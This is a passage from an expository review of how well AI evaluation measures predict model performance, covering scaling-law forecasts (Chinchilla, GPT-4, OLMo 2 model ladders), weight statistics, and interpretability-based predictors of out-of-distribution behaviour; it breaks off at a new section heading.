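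One measure counts how often a language model completes sentences with offensive words. This count indicates a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. To connect it with actual harm, researchers would also have to find out who read the sentences and how the words affected them. Only 26.9 per cent of the measures had an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate.

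A developer who treats a model's good fairness score as evidence that its users will not be harmed is relying on a connection that none of the 257 papers in the review had tested. Component measures may still predict harm. The review covers papers that proposed measures, and a paper can introduce a useful measure without following the people affected. Other researchers may also have studied those people after the review's search ended.

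Measures of environmental impact were the main exception to the focus on separate components. Of the 17 measures of sustainability, 15 assess the full system, and some combine the energy used at different stages of development. Combining these figures is unusually simple, since the total is the sum of the energy used at each stage. There is no such rule for unfair treatment, because a system with balanced training data and an accurate model can still treat people unfairly if, for instance, its face detector misses more people from one group.

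## Do size, training loss and weight statistics predict benchmark scores?

A single large language model has no modules to test separately, so attempts to forecast its scores mostly start from figures for the whole network. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, and developers want to know roughly what it will achieve before they pay for it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists this forecast, made from training compute, amount of text and parameter count, among ten examples of AI outcomes that people need to predict. The usual method is to predict the model's loss from its size and training data, then predict its score on a task from the loss.

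### From size and data to loss

The best-known formula for the first step comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and proposed

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training text, since the preceding words don't fully determine the next one. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is that due to limited training text. A and B determine how large these terms are, while α and β determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from models they have already trained.

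Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a graph in the original paper and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Hoffmann and colleagues had used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. For Chinchilla, N^0.3478 is about 5,915 and D^0.3658 about 27,740, so

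L = 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974.

An older model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters, four times as many as Chinchilla, but was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132, or about 2.00. The two models used about the same training compute, and the formula correctly ranks Chinchilla first. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0.

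The predicted difference in loss is tiny, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the next token (the geometric mean) from 13.5 to 13.9 per cent. The first formula gives no reason why this should produce a 7.6-point difference in exam scores, so the second step needs separate evidence.

The constants are also less certain than the loss they predict. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of B at 1,293, more than half of the estimate. They found that the constants printed in the 2022 paper fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early and partly because of rounding. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the third term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The unrounded original constants give Chinchilla a predicted loss of 1.92, close to the 1.97 from the new fit. But a developer who used the original constants to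 divide a budget between size and data would train on about 70 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the new fit.

Researchers were still discussing the fitting procedure in 2026. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual search, which tries 4,500 combinations of starting values and keeps the best result, because a search from only one combination can settle on a poor solution. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the data points and got different constants depending on whether the program minimised errors in the loss or in its logarithm.

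The formula describes models of similar design, tested on one kind of text. Constants fitted to one kind of text don't give the loss on another, because some text is much easier to predict. Chinchilla's loss, for example, is 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub and 0.667 on a collection of web pages.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The most famous forecast of a benchmark score skipped the loss. In its technical report on GPT-4, published in 2023, OpenAI described a prediction for HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It then fitted a curve to the results of smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute:

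−average(ln p) = aC^(−k),

where p is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the training compute, and a and k are constants to fit. OpenAI registered the forecast before it finished training GPT-4, so it couldn't adjust the curve to the result.

The forecast was very accurate for the group of problems OpenAI chose to display. It was almost as good for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

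OpenAI made the forecast easier in two ways. It used the logarithm of the success rate, which shows progress that an ordinary average hides. A rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100 barely changes the average score, but it reduces −ln p from 6.9 to 4.6. OpenAI also left out the hardest problems, for which small models provide almost no information. The forecast is therefore good evidence that a developer can predict some scores within one family of models, on problems that its small models sometimes solve. On another task OpenAI reported, its earlier models had got worse as they grew and GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a curve fitted to the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

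### A ladder of small models

OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training data, so outsiders can't repeat its calculation. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues published full details of a similar prediction for the open OLMo 2 models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024). They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and training each size on four amounts of text. They then used the ladder to predict the scores of two larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The ladder used about 1 per cent of the compute of the two larger models.

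For the first step, they replaced the ordinary loss with a "task loss", calculated from the probability that the model gives to the correct answer of each test question and divided by the answer's length in bytes. The formula has the same form as before, with new constants for each benchmark. For the second step, they used an S-shaped curve. The one for MMLU, with rounded constants, is

accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))).

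Bhagia and colleagues fitted a curve relating accuracy to loss, using about 1,400 checkpoints, or copies of the small models saved during training. On this curve, accuracy is 26 per cent when the loss is very high, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. It rises to 48 per cent at a loss of 0.80 and 52 per cent at 0.75, and approaches 100 per cent as the loss nears zero.

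For the 7-billion model, the first step gives a task loss of 0.45 + 0.208 + 0.095 = 0.753, and the second turns this into an accuracy of 51.5 per cent. The model actually scored about 49. With the unrounded constants, Bhagia and colleagues missed by only 0.6 points, so here too rounding matters. Their errors for all eight benchmarks were as follows:

| Benchmark | Questions | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
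|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points. That would be accurate enough to decide whether a training run is worth its cost, but not to choose between two designs whose scores differ by a point or two. The predictions for ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, both collections of school science questions, were wrong mainly because the first step predicted too high a loss.

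A developer can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest of their small models. Across ten benchmarks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the second step's error for the 7-billion-parameter model. They had already excluded two of the ten benchmarks from the main comparison as too noisy, so the average error of 4 points describes benchmarks chosen partly because they looked predictable.

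The task loss is a borderline internal measure, since calculating it requires the benchmark's own questions and answers. Bhagia and colleagues also tried the loss on ordinary web text, which doesn't require them. For the 7-billion-parameter model, using it instead of the task loss reduced the prediction error on ARC-Challenge from 10.4 points to 0.9, but raised it from 1.2 to 3.7 on HellaSwag and from 0.6 to 1.1 on MMLU. They still recommend the task loss, because MMLU and HellaSwag have by far the most questions and so give the most reliable comparison.

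All the models in the exercise had the same architecture and mixture of training text, so the result holds within one model family, and the constants would not apply to another developer's models.

### What the probability of the right answer leaves out

Why is accuracy harder to predict than loss? Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the difficulty to the wrong answers, in a 2024 paper titled *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*

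Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model chooses correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer, it chooses that one. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, but the score is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined how well training compute predicts the result at each step in scoring a question, using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the results followed the ranking of a family's models by compute. On ARC-Challenge, the probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. After they divided this probability by the total for all the available answers, as the scoring requires, only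 about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the figure further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the score changes only if one of them was nearly as probable as the correct answer, so the effects don't necessarily cancel out across questions. A better forecast would have to predict the probability of every wrong answer to every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these probabilities tend to rise with the correct answer's probability, but they vary by several orders of magnitude.

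Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, a version of the task loss that includes the wrong answers. It reduced the second step's average error from 3.6 to 2.75 per cent but made the combined forecast worse. An intermediate measure has to be predictable as well as closely related to the score, and this one was not predictable enough. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83 per cent accuracy, so an error of 0.6 per cent in the first step grew to 2.9 per cent in the final score. For MMLU, the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model missed by 9 points instead of 0.6.

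Whether benchmark scores can be predicted also depends on the question format. In the tests described so far, the model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability per byte. Benchmarks more often list all the options and require the model to answer with a letter. Small models can't do this and score at chance, so Bhagia and colleagues had no trend to extrapolate to larger models. The 7-billion-parameter model gained the ability quite suddenly, at around step 70,000 of 928,000, and at about the same time on every benchmark. They could predict its final MMLU score to within 0.3 points, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of its own training, which makes the prediction much less useful.

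### How many tasks follow the curve

Studies that report successful forecasts may have picked tasks suited to forecasting. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study. As the loss fell, performance on only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved along a smooth curve that a simple transformation, such as exponentiating the loss, would make straight. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or stayed flat and then jumped.

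The 39 per cent figure depends on what counts as predictable. Lourie and colleagues classed sudden jumps as irregular, even when they form an S-shaped curve. Bhagia and colleagues fitted curves of that shape, so their method might have predicted scores on some of these tasks if the small models had already reached the rising part of the curve. When every small model is still on the flat part, the data don't show where the rise will begin.

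The text used to measure loss can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their ability to answer questions in a conversation. The models trained on RedPajama did better when compared at the same loss on C4, but those trained on C4 did better when compared at the same loss on a collection of computer code.

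Finally, Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Three tasks showed clearly different trends in the two sets of results. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one set and followed a clean curve in the other. BoolQ showed no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques might overcome such problems, and their result applies to current practice.

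Work from 2026 suggests that the training text is the most important thing to hold constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size, amount of training or architecture, as long as the composition of the training text is fixed. The curve relating loss to ability differs greatly between tasks, and for some it is neither smooth nor always in the same direction. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), however, found that models of 14 to 600 million parameters all fell on a single curve for each task it tested, and that the curve never changed direction. This was true whether the models had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases of it. These models are very small, so the pattern may not hold for larger ones.

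When the mixture of training text changes, a single loss figure is no longer enough to predict benchmark scores. A model that has seen more mathematics and less fiction may have the same average loss as before and still do better at mathematics. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) needed the losses on over 200 separate sets of text to fit the relation between loss and benchmark scores accurately, which makes its method more complicated than a simple law with five constants.

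*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network, rather than fitting a fixed formula, to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's mean absolute error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for S-shaped curves based on the loss. The paper reports that the method also works for model families, architectures and tasks absent from the network's training data, which makes it the main exception to the rule that such forecasts hold only within one family. However, the network's inputs include past benchmark results, which are external evidence. The comparison with S-shaped curves doesn't separate the contribution of these results from that of the token losses, so it remains unclear how much the internal figures improve the predictions.

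### What training compute leaves out

Training compute is the easiest whole-network figure for outsiders to estimate, and they often use it to compare models from different companies. But compute alone can't distinguish a large model trained briefly from a smaller one trained for longer, as with Gopher and Chinchilla. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted task loss from compute instead of from size and data, the error in the 7-billion-parameter model's predicted loss rose from 1.3 to 4.3 per cent on MMLU. The error fell on the two ARC benchmarks, where the formula using size and data had done badly.

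Ranking models by total training compute can put them in the wrong order. In September 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year, yet GPT-5 did better on most benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, which follows training on the prediction of ordinary text and in which a model may practise solving problems and receive rewards for correct solutions. OpenAI had not published either model's training compute, so Epoch AI had to estimate both figures. Forecasts based on the compute of closed models are uncertain for the same reason.

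Post-training can also change a model's scores without changing the compute used for its initial training, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out. The paper therefore studies the best performance that models reach with a given amount of compute, instead of the average. This gives a partial prediction, an upper limit on what developers can achieve with current methods. Better post-training methods may raise that limit.

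How people use the finished model matters as well. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a regularity in how often a model solves a problem at least once in k independent attempts:

−ln(pass@k) ≈ uk^(−v),

where pass@k is the success rate with k attempts, and u and v depend on the model and benchmark. With u = 1 and v = 0.5, the success rate is 37 per cent for one attempt, 61 per cent for four and 78 per cent for sixteen. The weights, the size and the training loss are identical in all three cases. A forecast of a score therefore has to state the number of attempts, and the user must also have some way to recognise a correct solution.

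### Predictions from the weights alone

Someone who downloads a model may have no record of its training and no suitable test data. Several groups have tried to judge models from their weights alone.

Unterthiner and colleagues (2020) trained 120,000 small image-recognition networks with different settings. For each layer, they calculated simple statistics of the weights: the mean, the variance and a few percentiles, including the smallest and largest values. They then trained a second model to predict accuracy from these statistics. Its predictions accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in accuracy among networks it had not been trained on. It could also rank networks by accuracy when they were trained on other sets of images, and could do so for some with a different architecture, though ranking is easier than predicting exact accuracy.

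These networks had only about 5,000 parameters each, and many had trained badly because of unsuitable settings. Telling failed networks from successful ones is much easier than ranking good ones. Building the predictor also required testing a great many similar networks first, which would be too expensive with large language models.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney avoided this requirement in 2021 by using a theory of what well-trained weights look like. They examined hundreds of published networks. A layer's weights form a table W, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. In a well-trained layer, the density of large eigenvalues follows a power law, roughly proportional to λ^(−s) for eigenvalues of size λ. Calculating the exponent s requires no data, and a smaller s usually indicates a better network.

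They compared this measure with norms, which describe the overall size of the weights. Norms correlated well with the reported accuracy of well-trained networks, but often failed to distinguish those networks from poorly trained ones. Measures based on the power law did better at both tasks. They succeeded most clearly at ranking networks that shared an architecture, such as deeper and shallower versions of the same design, so the evidence is mainly about differences within a family.

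Martin and Mahoney later showed that a single correlation across mixed families of networks can hide how a measure performs within each family. They analysed networks from a contest in predicting accuracy on new data. Measures of the size of the weights did well across the whole collection but could do badly among networks of the same depth. The exponent ranked networks of the same depth well but could fail when depths varied.

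In the largest comparison of such measures, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image-recognition networks and tested how well over 40 measures predicted the generalisation gap. This gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. They varied one setting at a time, such as the width or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the gap. This guards against a measure that only reflects which setting the researchers changed.

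Many of the norms predicted the gap poorly, and some were correlated with it in the wrong direction. The most successful measures were based on sharpness, or how much a researcher can disturb the weights before the network starts making mistakes on its training data, so they require the training data as well as the weights. In 2020, Dziugaite and colleagues judged each measure by its performance in its worst setting instead of on average. By that standard, no existing measure was better than a coin toss at predicting which of two networks would have the larger gap.

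Even a perfect prediction of the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data would not give a benchmark score. A network that scores 60 per cent on both has no gap, while one that scores 99 per cent on training data and 90 per cent on new data has a gap of nine points but is much more useful.

Yang and colleagues took this into account when they tested such measures on language in a 2023 paper. They tried to predict performance itself, using 28 measures on hundreds of transformers they had trained and on 51 published ones from eight families, including GPT-2. Measures based on the power law correlated more strongly with performance than the more popular alternatives. But larger language models within a family usually perform better, so anyone who knows the parameter counts can already rank them fairly well. A weight statistic is worth calculating for this purpose only if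 it improves on that ranking, for instance by identifying a large model whose training went wrong.

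## Do a network's internal mechanisms predict its behaviour on new inputs?

If researchers know how a network solves the problems they have already tried, they may be able to predict what it will do with a different kind of problem. The network's mechanisms produce its answers, so they might show which answers will be wrong. Size and training loss can't show this because they are the same whatever the question. Since 2025, several groups have tested this kind of prediction, mostly on small networks or narrow tasks.

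### Networks that learn different rules from the same examples

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. The training examples contained only strings on which two rules agree. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()", for example. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings such as "())(", which the counting rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects.

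Every network scored at least 99 per cent on ordinary strings, but they differed widely on the new ones. Sixty-six networks accepted all the new strings, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90 per cent of them. Eighteen networks relied on the first symbol alone, a shortcut that would have given them a poor score on ordinary strings. A network's score on ordinary strings was therefore almost useless for predicting its behaviour on the new ones.

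Li and colleagues searched the attention heads for a sign of the nesting rule, using only ordinary strings. An attention head gives each position in the text a weight that determines how much information it takes from there. In some networks, the weights of one head separated the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from all the others. In "())(", the only such position is the third. If a head did this in at least 80 per cent of the ordinary strings that contained both kinds of position, they called it hierarchical and predicted that the network would follow the nesting rule.

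Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the new strings. But only 68 per cent of the networks that rejected more than half had such a head. Finding the head is therefore strong evidence that a network follows the nesting rule, while not finding it is much weaker evidence that the network doesn't.

To compare this forecast with others, Li and colleagues used a measure called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A predictor gives every network a score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule has a higher score than a randomly chosen network that doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They tried three predictors on networks that had played no part in building them:

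| Predictor | AUROC, familiar training settings | AUROC, new combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of the attention weights | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings were the number of layers, the number of heads per layer, and the weight decay, which controls how strongly training keeps the weights small. Someone who had already tested many networks with the same settings could predict the rule better from the settings than from the attention heads. For a new combination of layer number and weight decay, predictions from the settings were little better than guessing, but the internal measures still helped.

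Li and colleagues compared networks with the same depth and weight decay. Wherever such networks varied widely in behaviour, at least three-quarters of those with a hierarchical attention head did at least as well on the nesting rule as the median network without one. The heads therefore contain some information that the settings lack. Li and colleagues did not report the AUROC of a predictor that combines the settings with the heads, which would have directly measured how much predictive value the heads add.

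A much simpler external test would have beaten all three predictors, since a network's answers to a few dozen strings such as "())(" would reveal which rule it followed. The researchers had to know about the nesting rule to know which attention pattern to look for. They didn't need this knowledge to use the general statistics, but they had to train that predictor on 150 networks whose behaviour on the new strings was known.

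The same approach worked on a task closer to ordinary language. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" whether the network moves the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The two rules differ on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Having a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in sentences where the rules agree predicted whether a network would follow the correct rule, moving the main auxiliary, with an AUROC of 0.76. All 79 networks had the same training settings and perfect scores on these sentences, so neither could have predicted which networks would follow the correct rule.

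### How to find a causal variable

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be right, rather than which rule the model follows. Their paper, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. They first located causal variables. A causal variable is a quantity that the model computes on the way to its answer, and changing it changes the answer in a predictable way.

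One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies within a range, for example, "Does the following item cost between $5 and $10? Item: $3." Earlier researchers had proposed that language models solve this with two checks, one on whether the price is above the lower limit and one on whether it is below the upper limit. The answer is yes if both are true. To find the lower-limit check inside the model, a researcher can proceed as follows:

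1. Run the model on the prompt above. The price of $3 fails the lower-limit check and passes the upper-limit check, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a second prompt, with a range of $2 to $9 and an item that costs $7. This price passes both checks. Record the activations.
3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite part of its activations with the values from the second prompt. If that part holds the result of the lower-limit check, both checks are now true and the model should answer yes.
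4. Repeat this with thousands of pairs of prompts, and adjust which part to overwrite until the model's answers agree with the two-check algorithm as often as possible.

The part to overwrite need not be a set of individual neurons. Huang and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search, which looks for directions in the activations. If the rows of the matrix Q are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new activations are

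r(new) = r(first) − QᵀQ r(first) + QᵀQ r(second).

The formula replaces the first run's component along those directions with the second run's. Suppose there are only two activations, (3, 5) in the first run and (8, 1) in the second, and Q picks out the first number. The result is (8, 5). In a real model, the directions can involve thousands of neurons.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer that the algorithm requires. If the model does so after 920 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 0.92. Huang and colleagues used layers 8 to 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the lower-limit check and layers 11 and 12 for the upper-limit check.

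### From a causal variable to a forecast

Huang and colleagues' most successful way to use such a variable is counterfactual simulation. In another of their tasks, for example, the model has to name the country a city is in. The causal variable is the country, which they found in layers 13 and 14 at the end of the city's name.

Suppose the model answers "Peru" to a new prompt. The researcher copies the country variable from that run into, say, 20 older prompts about other cities, all of which the model answered correctly. If 18 of the 20 then produce "Peru", the new answer scores 0.9. If only six do, it scores 0.3. A high score indicates that the answer came through the mechanism that usually works, and a low score indicates that something else in the prompt influenced it. Calculating the score doesn't require knowing the right answer, so the method can miss some errors. If the model has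 learned the wrong country for a city, the usual mechanism may work perfectly and still produce the wrong answer.

They also tried value probing, a method that needs less compute. It trains a probe to read the variable's value and uses the probe's certainty as the score. For example, the network's answer is probably right if the probe gives one country a probability of 0.98, but doubtful if the highest probability is 0.4.

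Huang and colleagues tested the model on five tasks. Besides the tasks on prices and cities, it had to pick the name that occurs only once in a short story, answer MMLU exam questions, and obey an instruction not to reveal any knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways that left the correct procedure the same, such as using a different currency sign or writing names in Chinese. They judged all the scores by AUROC, which here is the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one.

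The closest thing to an external baseline was the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Another baseline was a probe that had learned to tell right from wrong answers by the activations at the end of the prompt. The results for seven of the ten changes were as follows:

| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
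|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names: written in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Cities: examples all from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU: misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter: reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

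The confidence column shows the best of four versions of the score. This favours the baseline, because nobody would know beforehand which version to use. Counterfactual simulation still averages 0.88 in these seven cases, compared with 0.78 for confidence. It beat every other method on eight of the ten changes.

Simulation had much less of an advantage on familiar inputs. Confidence was slightly better on ordinary MMLU questions (0.810 against 0.785), and the probe was better on prices and Harry Potter. In a further experiment with cities, simulation's advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. When the example cities in the prompt came from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell only from 90 to 89 per cent, and confidence and simulation predicted its errors about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.932. When the examples came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 per cent, and the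 AUROC of the best confidence score dropped to 0.739, while that of simulation stayed at 0.931.

This is the clearest evidence of added predictive value among the studies of mechanisms here. Huang and colleagues did not combine simulation with confidence, but a combined predictor could give the confidence score no weight. Given enough data to fit it, such a predictor should therefore do at least as well as simulation alone, which is about 0.10 better than confidence in the cases above.

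Huang and colleagues could have used a stronger external baseline. For example, they could have asked each question in several wordings and counted how often the answer stayed the same, or trained an assessor on the model's past results. Counterfactual simulation also has to run the model once for every older prompt it uses, and the same computing time would be enough to test many rewordings.

The method also requires a known algorithm for the task. MMLU questions range from abstract algebra to international law, and the only mechanism they are known to share is the one for choosing an option from a list. Simulation helped little there. Huang and colleagues did not run simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it needed too much computing power, so the evidence comes from models that are small by current standards.

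### Does a predictive pattern have to be a cause?

With a probe, researchers can show only that a pattern in the activations correlates with something, such as wrong answers. Showing causation requires an intervention, such as an ablation or swapping the country variable instead of only reading it with a probe.

Huang and colleagues found that many parts of a model had activations that predicted correctness on familiar prompts. Far fewer did on altered prompts, and those were mostly the parts that had a causal effect on the answer. In the task with names, a probe on activations outside the causal variable had an AUROC of 0.737 on ordinary prompts and 0.541 on prompts with Chinese names, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A probe on the causal variable fell from 0.914 to 0.806. A pattern that the model doesn't use may have accompanied right answers only because of some feature of the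 original prompts.

However, some activations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted errors poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these quantities easily whether or not its final answer is right. Similarly, a car needs fuel to run, but fuel levels are a poor predictor of which cars will break down if nearly all of them have a full tank.

Li and colleagues reported patterns that predict behaviour without causing it. In networks that form English questions, ablating the attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary changed the networks' tendency to choose the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average. They compare such patterns with inherited traits such as red hair, which can help predict how a person responds to painkillers, even though dyeing the hair would not change the response.

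For parentheses, Li and colleagues found two types of hierarchical head that were more common in networks that followed the nesting rule. One type always gave more attention to the positions that break the rule. The other did so only if the whole string ended with too many closing parentheses. To test the heads' effect, the researchers made every head attend equally to all positions. Networks with the first type then rejected fewer of the new strings, as expected, but networks with the second type rejected more. The second type had therefore been making networks less likely to apply the rule, even though it was more common in networks that followed it.

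This reversal appeared when the researchers sorted the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they sorted them by their behaviour on ordinary strings, as they did for the forecast, ablation tended to make networks with either type of head worse at the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads of the second type had changed their attention pattern on the new strings. So the heads that Li and colleagues used for prediction did not generally make networks worse at the rule, and the networks that form questions are the better example of a predictor that is not a cause.

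The two groups also predicted different things. Li and colleagues compared many networks trained on the same examples. A harmless by-product of learning a rule can identify which networks learned it, as long as new networks come from the same kind of training. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs given to a single model. In that case, a by-product can disappear when the wording changes, even though the model still answers the same way.

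Even an intervention establishes a cause only for the inputs tested. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention in the parentheses networks, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, but behaviour on the new strings often changed substantially. The sizes of the two effects had a correlation of only 0.24. Other parts of the networks may have been able to compensate on ordinary strings but not on new ones. An evaluator who ablated the heads and tested only ordinary strings would have wrongly concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

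### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a measure based on whether a model uses the same parts for different versions of a task. Such a measure would be useful to many more evaluators because it doesn't require an algorithm for the task. A model that adds two-digit and eight-digit numbers in the same way has probably learned a general method, while one that needs a separate method for every length will eventually be given a length for which it has none.

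Sun divides a task into subtasks, such as additions with numbers of different lengths. For each subtask, he ablates the connections between the model's parts one at a time, or estimates the effect of doing so. The importance of a connection e is

c(e) = average of [L(without e) − L(intact)],

where L is a measure of the model's performance on a problem. The complete list of these values is a "soft circuit". It gives every connection a degree of importance, instead of dividing them into those inside and outside the circuit.

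He then ranks the connections by importance for each subtask and compares the rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. If two rankings of four connections differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is 0.8. Circuit stability is the average ρ over pairs of subtasks, with common subtasks counting more. A task can be divided in many ways, so a model counts as stable at a level ε only if the average exceeds ε for every division the researcher considers.

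The first case study was addition by Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters. Each number had between one and eight digits, which gives 64 subtasks. When Sun linked subtasks whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed about five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second, though the order makes no difference to the sum. On 1,000 problems per subtask, the model was usually more accurate with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. A threshold of 0.4 gives only one group, and a threshold of 1 puts each subtask in its own group, but a separate grouping method that doesn't use this threshold gave similar results.

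The second study tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on logical expressions. Adding parentheses around "not True" in "not not True" cannot change the answer, so the model should treat both versions alike. But it used significantly different circuits for them, and its accuracy fell by 40 per cent when Sun added the parentheses. Parentheses can matter in expressions with "and", since "(not True) and False" is false while "not (True and False)" is true. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits with and without parentheses, but its accuracy remained steady. High stability is therefore not always better, and an evaluator has to know which versions of a task should need the same procedure.

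In the third study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, such as one about a footballer scoring a touchdown. Both accuracy and circuit stability rose when prompts led the models to write out their reasoning first. There were no obvious subtasks, so Sun divided the questions at random into five sets. He acknowledges that this mostly measures how much the soft circuit varies from sample to sample. With two models and one task, the result can't show whether greater stability caused the higher accuracy.

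None of the three studies tested a forecast on a kind of problem not used in the measurement. To calculate the soft circuit for eight-digit additions, a researcher needs eight-digit problems with their answers, and running the model on those problems gives its accuracy directly. Sun found plausible explanations for gaps in performance, but he reports no comparison with an external predictor, so he has not shown that his measure improves prediction. A stricter experiment would measure stability on numbers of up to four digits, predict the accuracy on longer ones, and compare the prediction error with that of a curve fitted to the scores on short numbers.

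### A contest to predict fragile solutions

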